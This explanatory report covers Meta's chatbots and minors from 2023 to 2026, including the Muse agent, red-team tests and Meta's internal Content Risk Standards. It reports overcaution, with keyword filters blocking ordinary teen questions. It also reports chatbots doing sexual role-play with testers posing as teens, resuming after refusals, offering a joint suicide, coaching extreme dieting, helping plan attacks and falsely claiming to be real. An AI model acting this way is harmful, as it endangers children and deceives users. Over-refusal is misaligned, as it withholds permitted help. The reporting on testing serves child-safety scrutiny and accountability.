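# Meta's record with AI chatbots and minors before the November 2026 warnings about Muse

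## What is Muse, and which earlier Meta chatbots does the dispute involve?

In November 2026, AI experts and online child safety campaigners warned that Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, creates severe risks for children and teenagers, even though Meta's rules bar anyone under 18 from using it. Their warnings, which also covered a small handheld device called Muse Charm, appeared in the TechRadar feature *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* on 13 November.

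Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has offered chatbots in its apps since 2023. It allowed teenagers to use them. In 2025 journalists reported sexual conversations between those chatbots and test accounts posing as minors, and the news agency Reuters described internal Meta rules that permitted some conduct of this kind. Muse came later and has a different purpose and age limit, but some of the product names overlap confusingly.

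### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Users send it requests in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp, much as they would text a friend. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and make purchases. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) says it can also order groceries and telephone customer service on a user's behalf. One early user reported that Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another that it had negotiated a lower internet bill.

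Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the user's data. It opens a web browser there, keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs permission. A separate program called Sentinel controls its access to the internet and to connected services. Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Sending an email or buying something normally requires the user's consent. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex, so Muse can proceed with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

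These controls address the risk that an agent will do something its user doesn't want, and have little to do with the user's age.

Other features matter more to a dispute about children. Users name their Muse, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates. It remembers details mentioned only once and makes suggestions without being asked. Two weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Muse Realtime Avatar, which lets people talk with Muse in real time through an avatar of their choice. He said users could have "long conversations" while Muse worked in the background, ABC News reported. Most of this is free, so price is no great obstacle to a teenager. Meta sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, but Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users.

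The age limit was public from launch day, when ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report, described Muse as a product for people 18 and over. Meta's own launch post did not mention the limit, and its title called Muse an agent "Built for Everyone". That phrase fits poorly with an adults-only rule, though in context it refers to ease of use, since Meta goes on to promise that people need no technical experience.

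Muse was available only in the United States at first. TechRadar included Canada in the September rollout and reported in mid-November that Muse had reached Japan and Singapore, with India to follow. *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) reports that Muse had also reached the United Kingdom by 27 November, and that the terms of service there protect consumers far more than the American terms do.

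The first criticisms of Muse were about privacy and security. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant whom ABC News quoted in September, said he would not trust Meta with so much access to personal information. Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple device security, warned that attackers could exploit the access Muse needs to function, and advised people not to install it. Amazon blocked the agent from its website. None of the critics in the ABC News report mentioned children.

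### Muse Charm

Zuckerberg unveiled Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to Muse without a phone, at Meta's annual Connect conference on 23 September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), most of its front is a touchscreen about two inches across that mainly displays the Muse mascot, whose appearance the owner can change. It also has a microphone, two cameras and a fingerprint sensor, according to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026). It connects directly to the mobile network, and its $299 price includes a year of cellular service.

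Reviewers almost immediately compared the Charm device to a Tamagotchi. Moon (2026) did so on the day of the announcement, in *Meta put Muse in a Tamagotchi like 'Charm' device*. A Tamagotchi is an egg-shaped toy from the 1990s with a small screen and a virtual pet that the owner has to feed and look after, and millions of children carried one on a keyring. The resemblance is central to the complaint about minors. TechRadar contrasted the 18+ label with a product that looks "more like a customizable toy".

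The same article referred to always-on microphones and ambient recording. Meta's product page for the device describes more limited listening. One press summons Muse, and a picture shows the character listening after that press. But Meta also advertises note-taking there, with a screen that records a meeting as it happens, so the device can listen for long stretches once its owner has started it. People nearby may not know it is listening.

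Nobody could buy a Muse Charm when the warnings appeared. Tsai (2026), in *Muse Charm*, quotes a MacRumors report that Meta opened orders on 1 December and set the launch for 3 December. In mid-November the experts had to judge a design and announced features, with no record yet of how children behave around the device. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, reported that buyers at first had to ask Muse itself to order one. By 3 December, Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) also listed the company's Meta Lab stores. Online purchases go through a service for adults, but any buyer can give the device to a child afterwards.

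### Meta AI, AI characters and AI Studio

Meta AI is the company's general chatbot. Meta introduced it in September 2023, first for users in the United States, and later placed it inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp in many other countries. Meta released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025. People can ask the chatbot questions, have it draft text or generate images, and bring it into a group chat by typing its name.

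Meta did not restrict Meta AI to adults. The company's social apps generally admit users from 13, and the chatbot was included in them. ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which Meta hosts on its website for families, told parents in April 2025 that Meta AI was "available to everyone" and that content standards governed what it could produce. The guide advised them to ask their teenagers which AI tools they used and what they liked about them. Minors were still using Meta AI in the summer of 2026, when Meta began alerting parents to children's conversations with it about suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*).

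Muse Spark is a language model, the underlying system that produces text. Meta released it earlier in 2026, and it powers the Muse agent (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). It also powers Meta AI in the smart glasses that Meta announced in June 2026, so an adults-only agent and a chatbot that teenagers may use can run on the same model. They can still behave differently, because a company can give each product its own instructions, filters and permissions.

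AI characters are chatbots that answer in the role of a persona, based on a standing description of its name, personality and way of talking. Meta launched 28 of them alongside Meta AI in September 2023, several with the faces of celebrities. Snoop Dogg, for example, lent his likeness to a game master for text adventures. Meta dropped the celebrity versions within a year.

Meta replaced them with AI Studio, a much larger project that opened in the United States in July 2024. It let ordinary users build their own characters and share them, and let influencers and other creators make automated versions of themselves that replied to fans. From then on Meta no longer wrote most of the personas on its apps, although it still ran the model behind them and decided which characters to show to whom. Teenagers could message many of these characters one to one until Meta announced in January 2026 that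 it would suspend their access.

### Chatbots, companions and agents

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, while the word "agent" describes what a system can do. In an example from the Associated Press report on the launch of Muse, a chatbot helps draft an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a suitable reply and send it. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for that purpose, and many AI characters invited such use, but a person can also confide in a general assistant that nobody designed as a friend.

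The three categories can therefore overlap in a single product, as they already do in Muse. Chow (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried*, found that older Americans have started using it for companionship as well as for everyday tasks. Younger people who got hold of Muse would probably also use it for companionship, given its chosen name, face, voice and long memory. This is a guess based on the design and on adult behaviour, since the Time article was about older users.

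The difference between a chatbot and an agent changes the risks to children. With Meta's earlier chatbots, people feared harm from the conversation, both from what the software said and from how attached young users became to it. An agent can hold the same conversation, and it may also have access to an inbox, a payment method and a browser.

The 2025 controversies were about Meta AI and AI characters, which Meta let teenagers use. Meta's Content Risk Standards, the internal rules that Reuters described, date from the same period, more than a year before Muse existed. Tests and documents from 2025 can be evidence of the risks Meta was willing to accept and how quickly it corrected them, but not of how Muse responds to a 14-year-old. Anyone who applies them to Muse is inferring from the company's past conduct.

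### Teen Accounts and age assurance

Much of Meta's answer to its critics depends on knowing which users are minors. Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced on Instagram in September 2024 and began extending to Facebook and Messenger in 2025, apply restrictive settings by default to users under 18. They make an Instagram profile private, limit who can message the user and reduce exposure to sensitive content. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. These protections work only if Meta places the user in the right age group, so a 14-year-old who signs up with an adult's birth date gets an adult account.

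Age assurance refers to methods of establishing a user's age. The weakest is asking for a date of birth without checking it. Checking an identity document is far more reliable, but the user has to hand over sensitive data, and many young people have no suitable document. Software can also estimate age from a video selfie or from account information such as the ages of a person's contacts. These estimates are convenient but least reliable near the age cutoff, because a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old look and act much the same.

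Meta's minimum age varies by product. Its terms for headsets and wearable devices set a minimum age of 13 for an account but let parents open one for a child aged 10 to 12, though not every device supports these accounts. The minimum age for Muse is 18, and the effectiveness of that limit too depends on how it is enforced.

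## What did Meta's chatbots say when testers posed as teenagers?

Most of the public evidence about how Meta's chatbots treated minors comes from adults posing as teenagers. A tester registers an account with a teenager's birth date, or tells the chatbot a teenager's age, then raises a subject that could put a child at risk and records the replies. Software companies call this red teaming and use it to find failures before their customers do. Reporters, campaigners and academics repeatedly tested Meta's products this way between January 2025 and mid-2026.

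### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

The first large set of results appeared on 26 April 2025, in The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*. After learning that staff in several Meta departments were worried about the company's chatbots, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and a wide range of user-built AI characters over several months from January. The testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. Some of their Instagram accounts had a 13-year-old's birth date, and in some conversations the tester began by giving an age and school grade.

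Both Meta AI and the user-made characters took part in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors, and sometimes escalated it. A conversation might begin with an innocent romantic scene, move on to kissing, and become explicit once the tester agreed to continue. This happened even when testers gave an age, and Meta AI routinely made the user's youth part of the story, mentioning a developing body and keeping the meetings secret from parents.

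Meta had paid celebrities, including the actors Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena, for the right to use their voices, in some cases with seven-figure sums. It had assured them that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The Journal found that the chatbots talked about sex just as readily in those voices. In one test, Meta AI, speaking as Cena, described a graphic sexual scenario to a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. The chatbot could also use Bell's voice to talk about romantic encounters as the princess she had played in a Disney film, and Disney demanded that Meta stop.

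When a tester asked how a police officer would react to a scene with a 17-year-old, Meta AI narrated an arrest. The reporters wrote that this showed the chatbots were aware that such behaviour was wrong and illegal, but a language model can write a plausible arrest without being aware of anything. The exchange does show that the text linked the character's age to a crime and that nothing in the product ended the scene.

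In other tests, adults talked to chatbots playing children. One popular character claimed to be a 12-year-old boy and promised to hide a relationship with an adult man from its parents. Another, presented as a schoolgirl, steered users towards sexual scenes. The Journal gave Meta transcripts of that character's conversations in February 2025 and found it still available two months later. A character posing as a high-school junior from Oakland, California, suggested that a 43-year-old reporter in the city meet it at a real café within six blocks of him. No minor took part in these conversations, so the worry is that adults could use the characters to rehearse abuse.

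When testers posed as minors, Meta AI often refused or steered them towards something harmless, such as building a snowman. But testers could regularly get past this by asking to go back to the earlier scene, which takes no technical skill and is something a persistent teenager might try.

Meta's own staff had reached similar conclusions. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even after a tester gave their age as 13. Staff had also warned that looser limits would give adults access to sexualised child personas and minors access to chatbots that would engage in sexual fantasy with them. An employee objected to testing such capabilities on young people whose brains were still developing.

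According to the Journal's sources, Meta loosened its restrictions after a 2023 hacking conference, where its chatbot proved harder for contestants to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers told staff that Mark Zuckerberg was upset at the team's caution, and Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. He later vetoed a proposal to limit companionship chatbots to older teenagers, the sources said, but agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. The Journal observed the test conversations directly, but its account of Zuckerberg's role relies largely on unnamed sources.

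Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. Its spokesman described such use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people spending hours manipulating the product. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the company did not deny that its chatbots had behaved this way.

After The Wall Street Journal shared its findings, Meta created a version of Meta AI for registered teen accounts that would not take role-play beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. But in the days before the Journal published its report, Meta AI still often allowed sexual role-play with users who said they were underage. The new restriction seems to have depended on the birth date attached to the account. If so, a 14-year-old whose account listed an adult's birth date could state their real age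 and still get the adult chatbot.

ParentsTogether Action, an American campaign group, ran a smaller test that spring in which a tester posed as a 14-year-old. Meridian Magazine reports that Meta AI engaged in romantic role-play as an adult, offered alcohol and encouraged lying to parents. This gives the Journal's findings some independent support. In May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published a letter to Meta from 28 state attorneys general's offices. Its footnotes show that its account of the chatbots' behaviour comes from the Journal, so the letter is not further independent evidence of that behaviour.

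### What a rate of 0.02% can tell

Meta argued that such conversations were rare. According to EMARKETER, the company said sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

The percentage alone doesn't show how many sexual responses teenagers received. If, to use invented numbers, 500,000 teenagers each received 200 responses in those 30 days, 0.02% of the 100 million total would be 20,000 sexual responses.

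Those 20,000 sexual responses could have reached many teenagers or few. If every response had the same independent chance of being sexual, the probability that a given teenager received at least one during the month would be 1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰, or about 3.9%. About 19,600 teenagers would have received at least one, and most of them only one. But sexual role-play tends to come in long exchanges. If each affected teenager received 40 sexual responses, the same total would involve only 500 teenagers, or one in 1,000, each of whom would have had a prolonged sexual conversation with a chatbot.

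The rate also doesn't show how often the chatbot gave a sexual reply when a teenager tried to start a romantic or sexual conversation. Most responses were presumably about homework, football or what to wear, where a sexual reply was never likely. If only 50,000 of the 100 million responses followed a romantic or sexual prompt, and all the sexual responses were among them, Meta's safeguards failed on 40% of those prompts. If there were 10 million such prompts, the failure rate would be 0.2%, but the overall rate would still be 0.02%.

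The Journal tested how the chatbots responded after a minor raised the subject of sex, while Meta's figure covered everything minors talked about, so both could be right. The figure makes it implausible that teenagers typically used Meta's AI for sexual conversation, but the Journal had not claimed that they did.

If Meta identified minors by the age on their accounts, its count also left out every teenager who had signed up as an adult. The total depends on what Meta's systems recognise as sexual, and later testers found that those systems could miss a description of abuse that used no explicit words.

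### Fairplay and over 80 organisations

On 7 May 2025, Fairplay (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, and more than 80 other groups and individuals sent Zuckerberg an open letter. They demanded that Meta immediately stop offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, and that it withdraw every companion chatbot that simulated a child or teenager, regardless of who was using it.

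The signatories ranged across American politics, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. Others included Mental Health America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who has argued that smartphones and social media harm adolescents. Several of the groups are named after children who died.

The organizations took their account of the chatbots' conduct from the Journal. They also argued that human-like chatbots draw users into one-sided relationships, citing studies of adults who became dependent on them, and that children are less able than adults to cope. The most serious harm they mentioned involved another company, Character.AI. In the accompanying press release, Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025), Megan Garcia described the suicide of her 14-year-old son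 after a sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She feared that Meta, with its far larger reach, could do more damage than a start-up.

The groups also said that no promise about safety, parental controls or guardrails would satisfy them, because Meta had told parents its chatbots were suitable for all ages while, they wrote, it knew of the harm. They also cited court filings against Instagram alleging that the company had kept features it knew were bad for young users. By this reasoning, Meta's history disqualified it from offering companions to minors, however good its future safeguards. Someone who accepts this argument will also be slow to trust Meta's assurances about a different product.

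### Common Sense Media's assessment

The Journal had focused on sex. Four months later the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates films, apps and other media for families, published an assessment that also covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and hate speech. Its staff worked for two months with clinical psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab, according to The Washington Post's *Instagram’s chatbot helped teen accounts plan suicide* (2025). Using nine accounts registered to teenagers, adult testers tried the AI characters and Meta AI, the latter in its own app and in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp.

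The findings on suicide attracted the most attention. When testers raised the subject, Meta AI in one case offered to take part in a joint suicide, and it brought the plan up again in later conversations. About one conversation in five led to an appropriate intervention, such as a crisis line number. Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI programmes, told a Senate subcommittee that this figure covered conversations where the testers' prompts clearly contained suicide or self-harm content (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025), so Meta could not blame the result on overly subtle hints.

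Unlike Meta's 0.02%, the one-in-five figure measures how the chatbot reacted after a teenager had apparently disclosed a danger, which is when a safeguard matters most. Neither Torney nor the Post gave the number of conversations behind it, so its precision is unclear. If the chatbot responded properly in 4 out of 20 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 6% to 44%. With 40 out of 200, it would be roughly 15% to 26%. Even if the true rate were 44%, most disclosures would not get a proper response.

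Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* describes a chatbot that helped plan extreme diets and recommended weight-loss influencers to accounts showing clear symptoms of eating disorders. The chatbot's memory, which keeps notes about users to personalise later conversations, made this worse. For one test account, the notes filled up with falling weights and hunger but left out the tester's remarks about loving her sister and liking history. The chatbot then brought up weight again in later conversations.

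Meta AI and the AI characters also played out scenes of drug use. Some of these turned sexual, and sometimes the character, not the tester, suggested the drugs. Characters claimed to be real people with families and school lives, and one said it had noticed the tester at school. Some sent sexualised pictures of themselves to teen accounts. Yet Meta AI refused to answer ordinary questions about friendship and growing up. Common Sense Media blamed keyword filters and asked Meta to replace them with systems that consider context. A keyword filter can block a harmless question because it contains a sensitive word, and miss a dangerous conversation that contains none.

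A tester used mostly indirect language to describe sexual contact with a teacher, and Meta AI kept asking curious questions without suggesting that she tell a trusted adult. The assessors found that the chatbot had become much better at filtering sexual content for teen accounts since the fixes Meta made after the Journal investigation publicised that problem, though it still let some explicit role-play through.

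The assessment lists user-made characters among those that teenagers could message, but the Journal reported that Zuckerberg had agreed months earlier to bar registered teen accounts from them. The ban may have been incomplete, or Meta may have relaxed it.

Common Sense Media (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI, and started a petition for Meta to bar minors. It wanted Meta to rebuild the system before letting teenagers back. The organisation had already taken a side by signing the Fairplay letter in May, but its word was not the only evidence for its findings.

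The Post's technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, ran his own tests and got milder results on suicide. When he mentioned it bluntly, Meta AI often closed the conversation and sometimes gave a hotline number. He noted that his conversations were shorter and less realistic than those of Common Sense Media's testers. His results on eating disorders were just as bad as theirs. The chatbot gave him dangerous dieting advice, drew up a severely restrictive meal plan and produced pictures of emaciated women. It also started bringing up weight loss unprompted in other conversations.

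Meta told the Post that it did not permit content encouraging suicide or eating disorders, that it was working on the problems, and that it was looking into what its chatbot had remembered about Fowler's test account. Common Sense Media had written that parents could not monitor or block these conversations. Meta replied that parents using Instagram's supervision tools could see the names of the AI characters their teenager had messaged in the past week. Those parents could not see the messages themselves, and the Post found no way to turn Meta AI off.

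Torney complained to the senators that Meta had responded to the findings only through its crisis communications team. Common Sense Media had sent the company the findings two business days before publication, as it usually does. Other AI companies, he testified, usually responded through their safety staff.

### The chatbot of a 16-year-old actor

In late August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of AI characters that imitated famous people without their consent. Most imitated adults, but Meta had also let users publish characters based on child celebrities, including a 16-year-old film actor. When a Reuters tester asked that character for a picture of the actor at the beach, it generated a lifelike shirtless image and added an admiring comment.

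The minor at risk here was the person depicted, whether or not he had an account, so no age check on users would have protected him. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's tools should not have produced any pictures of child celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity characters shortly before the report appeared, and Stone declined to comment on the removals.

This finding needs less interpretation than most of the others. A rule against making such images of a real child should hold every time, so a single image shows that the rule failed.

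### Can test accounts stand in for teenagers?

Meta's objection to the Journal's tests is partly fair. Testers choose the most dangerous subjects, keep pressing after a refusal and publish the worst replies. A chatbot can also give a safe answer to a prompt on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Alarming transcripts therefore prove that a product on general release could produce such replies, but they don't show how many teenagers received anything similar.

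Torney went further in *Your Teen's AI Buddy Can Be a Danger* (Sultan, 2026), saying that harm from Meta's chatbot was both serious and very likely to occur. The tests support the claim that the harm is serious, but showing that it is very likely requires evidence about real users. The most direct evidence would be a random sample of teenagers' actual conversations, which only Meta holds.

*Incident 1200*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, notes that the evidence about suicide and eating disorders came from structured testing by a third party, with no confirmed harm to an identified user. It still classes the chatbots' behaviour as an incident because it occurred in a live product that adolescents could use.

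However, Meta's word "hypothetical" goes too far. People who worked on its AI characters told the Journal that users mainly wanted them for companionship, often with romantic overtones. Torney cited a nationally representative poll in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, though the poll covered every company's products. Red teaming can exaggerate a danger, but it can also understate it, because a teenager in distress may talk for longer than any tester and return the next day.

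The internal note about failures "within a few prompts" is the most direct evidence against the claim that people had to spend hours manipulating the chatbots. Meta's own later tests also undercut that claim. In New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, New York University professor Damon McCoy cited internal tests in which its chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That is the highest rate in a set of tests, not an estimate of how often the chatbots fail in everyday use. But the figure came from Meta, which had no reason to make its product look worse than it was.

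Meta also had contractors pose as teenagers to test its competitors' chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises a WIRED investigation into the project, called Cannes internally. Hundreds of contractors opened accounts with birth dates that made them under 18, sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI prompts on subjects such as suicide, sex and drugs, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. The chatbots' makers did not know about the project. One round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, and the project was still active in April 2026.

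Meta reasonably called its tests of other chatbots routine safety work. The same description fits Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI that summer. Because Meta relies on such tests to judge other chatbots, it is poorly placed to dismiss the method when the results concern its own, although it can still argue about how often the failures occur.

### Tests after September 2025

Test results go out of date quickly because companies often change their models and filters. Common Sense Media checked again on 12 September 2025, two weeks after its report and after Meta had said it had fixed the problems. Torney told the senators that the group's researchers could still get harmful replies about eating disorders.

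In November 2025 Common Sense Media and the Stanford lab published a broader comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, in which experts using teen accounts sent thousands of prompts that signalled mental distress. They judged all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that performance fell sharply in longer conversations of the kind teenagers really have. This gives some support to Fowler's suspicion that his short tests had made Meta AI look safer on suicide than it was. The comparison also shows that other companies' chatbots had similar failures.

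Meta ranked near the bottom when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. They ran hundreds of tests on the free default versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). The testers used accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland (Better Internet for Kids, 2026).

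ASIS International reports that Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses and that only Perplexity, at 100%, did worse. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, so the technology of the time could recognise these requests. Meta told CNN that it had put in a fix but did not say what it was, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026).

By the summer of 2026 Meta AI was performing very differently, at least against direct attempts to extract harmful material. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four companies' chatbots against kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill. They made 420 attempts, each using several messages to coax a chatbot into producing forbidden content, and 35% succeeded. The success rate against Meta AI was 5%, or about three of 60 attempts, the lowest for any public chat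 product in the audit. The rate for the public version of Google's Gemini was 67%.

Meta AI resisted because a classifier, a separate program that screens messages for banned content, blocked the attack before the language model could answer. When the researchers tried to get material that would induce a child to self-harm, it ended the exchange. Steel and colleagues call this method blunt but effective.

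The two teams tested different harms, used different prompts and scored the replies differently, so the fall from 97% to 5% doesn't measure Meta's progress, though it is too large to ignore. The Canadian audit also left out child sexual abuse material, for legal reasons, and its attacks did not resemble the romantic role-play that the Journal tested. Blocking a request for forbidden material is also easier than noticing, over a long and friendly conversation, that a teenager is in trouble, which is the task Meta AI did worst at in 2025.

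## What did Meta's internal rules allow chatbots to say to children?

On 14 August 2025, less than four months after The Wall Street Journal published its tests of the chatbots, Reuters reported that Meta's written rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The rules were in an internal document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told the people training the chatbots what to permit. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

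Jeff Horwitz, the reporter, had joined Reuters from the Journal less than two months earlier and described his work on Meta's chatbots and children as one project spanning both employers. The two investigations are therefore not fully independent, but Meta confirmed the document, so its existence doesn't rest on his reporting alone. His reporting on Meta won a prize in 2026, and the full article appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

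### How the standards worked

The standards were more than 200 pages long and covered Meta AI and the AI characters on Meta's apps. They defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

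Much of the document consisted of worked examples. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025) describes sample prompts paired with acceptable and unacceptable replies, and the reasoning for each.

Companies need this kind of handbook because of how they train chatbots. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, so it can write love scenes as well as recipes. Typically, a human reviewer then reads a prompt and the chatbot's answer, finds the closest case in the guidelines and marks the answer as acceptable or as a violation. Engineers use many thousands of these judgements to adjust the model, train filters and score new versions before release. Meta hires some reviewers through outside firms. Smith (2025) reported that contract workers from two of these firms, Alignerr and Outlier, read people's conversations with Meta's chatbots.

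If a reply is acceptable under the handbook, reviewers are supposed to pass it even if they find it disturbing, and the model is not corrected.

### What a chatbot could say to a child

One section of the standards dealt with users who describe themselves as children, according to *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025). The permissions therefore applied even when users had told the chatbot they were children, so Meta could not explain the rules by the difficulty of working out a user's age.

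The main rules on minors, set out below, come mostly from the Reuters report, with further details from Bellan and from Belanger's *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (2025).

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | Exchanges that are "romantic or sensual" | Describing sexual actions to the child during role-play |
| Romantic role-play with a minor, such as a user in high school | Leading the user to a bed, describing embraces and kisses, promising lasting love | Suggesting that "our love will blossom tonight" |
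| Comments on a child's body | Terms that "evidence their attractiveness", even for an eight-year-old | For a child under 13, terms indicating that the child is "sexually desirable" |
| Images of children fighting | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |

The rule on comments about a child's body included the example that caused the most outrage. In the sample prompt, a user who claims to be eight takes off their shirt and asks what the chatbot thinks. The reply that the document listed as acceptable admired the child's body at length. To apply both halves of the rule, a reviewer would have to distinguish this kind of admiration of a half-dressed child from sexual interest.

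The reported ban on describing a child as sexually desirable covered only children under 13, which is also odd because the only minors supposed to be using the chatbots were aged 13 to 17. The reported ban on describing sexual actions had no such age limit. Reuters quoted only a small part of the document, and another passage may have covered comments about older teenagers. It is unclear from the published wording whether a chatbot could call a 15-year-old sexually desirable.

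Democratic senator Edward Markey (2025) objected in a letter to Zuckerberg that Meta claims to keep children off its platforms but had repeatedly written examples of chatbots talking to them. That criticism is weaker than his others, because children under 13 do get onto Meta's apps by lying about their age, and reviewers need to know what a chatbot should do when one admits it. A good rule would have required the chatbot to end the scene.

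These rules also help explain the Journal's results. The explicit role-play its reporters recorded in early 2025 would have broken even the Content Risk Standards, so in those cases Meta's safeguards failed to enforce the company's own limit. But the rules allowed the romantic scenes that often came first. Meta was relying on a language model to play a romantic scene with a child and stop before the scene turned sexual, and the model often failed to stop.

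After the Journal shared its findings, Meta AI stopped role-play on teen accounts at roughly the point where the standards already prohibited it. Meta may therefore have started enforcing its existing rule more strictly in the spring of 2025, while its rules still permitted romance until August.

The standards also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. In a companion article, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old from New Jersey, suffered a fatal fall in March 2025 while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta-made persona that had assured him it was real and given him an address. Characters had also told testers on teen accounts that they were real.

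### "Acceptable" did not mean ideal

The document included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz explained that "acceptable" marked the point at which Meta would leave the model alone, even if the result was a little unfortunate.

Setting a minimum like this is normal, because chatbots produce many dull or clumsy answers and reviewers need to know which ones to accept. But Meta set its minimum very low. Its standards allowed a chatbot to tell someone that the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer involved healing crystals, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate.

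The caveat gives Meta a partial defence. The published passages are evidence that reviewers were not supposed to correct a chatbot that courted children, but not that the company wanted its chatbots to do so or rewarded them for it. With Meta's products, leaving such behaviour uncorrected was probably enough to cause trouble. Horwitz told Hendrix that the company's digital companions routinely flirted, and that it was hard to keep a conversation from drifting that way without firmly objecting. If a model already tends to flirt and reviewers don't correct it, the flirtation will reach users.

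Meta wrote more protective instructions for some other requests. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the standards suggested deflecting with an image of her holding an enormous fish. Reuters reported no similar deflection for romantic conversations started by a child.

### Why critics thought a written permission was worse than a failed filter

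Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action, the campaign group that had tested Meta AI that spring, said a policy explicitly allowing such conversations was "not an oversight" but a system designed to normalise inappropriate interactions with minors, Common Dreams reported. The published wording doesn't establish that purpose, but she was right that a rule is a different kind of evidence from a bad chatbot reply.

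When a filter fails, testers can recognise the bad reply because it breaks a company rule. Engineers then trace the cause, and the next version should do better. But if the rules mistakenly permit the reply, a reviewer who follows them marks it as acceptable. It is never counted as a violation, and the product can pass an internal safety test while doing exactly what parents fear. Markey asked Meta whether its red-teaming staff had access to the standards. If they judged replies by those standards, they would have had no reason to report a chatbot that told a 14-year-old it loved them.

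*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collected responses from nine specialists. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, wrote that people at every level of Meta had approved shocking standards. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said Meta was putting engagement before safety. Current and former employees who had worked on Meta's chatbots also told Reuters that the rules reflected an emphasis on keeping people engaged.

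The document also weakened social media companies' long-standing argument that they only host what others write. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform producing troubling material itself is different from one letting a user post it. She said the law on this was unsettled but the moral difference was clear. Horwitz was fairly confident that Meta would forbid a human user from talking to a child in the way its standards allowed a chatbot to.

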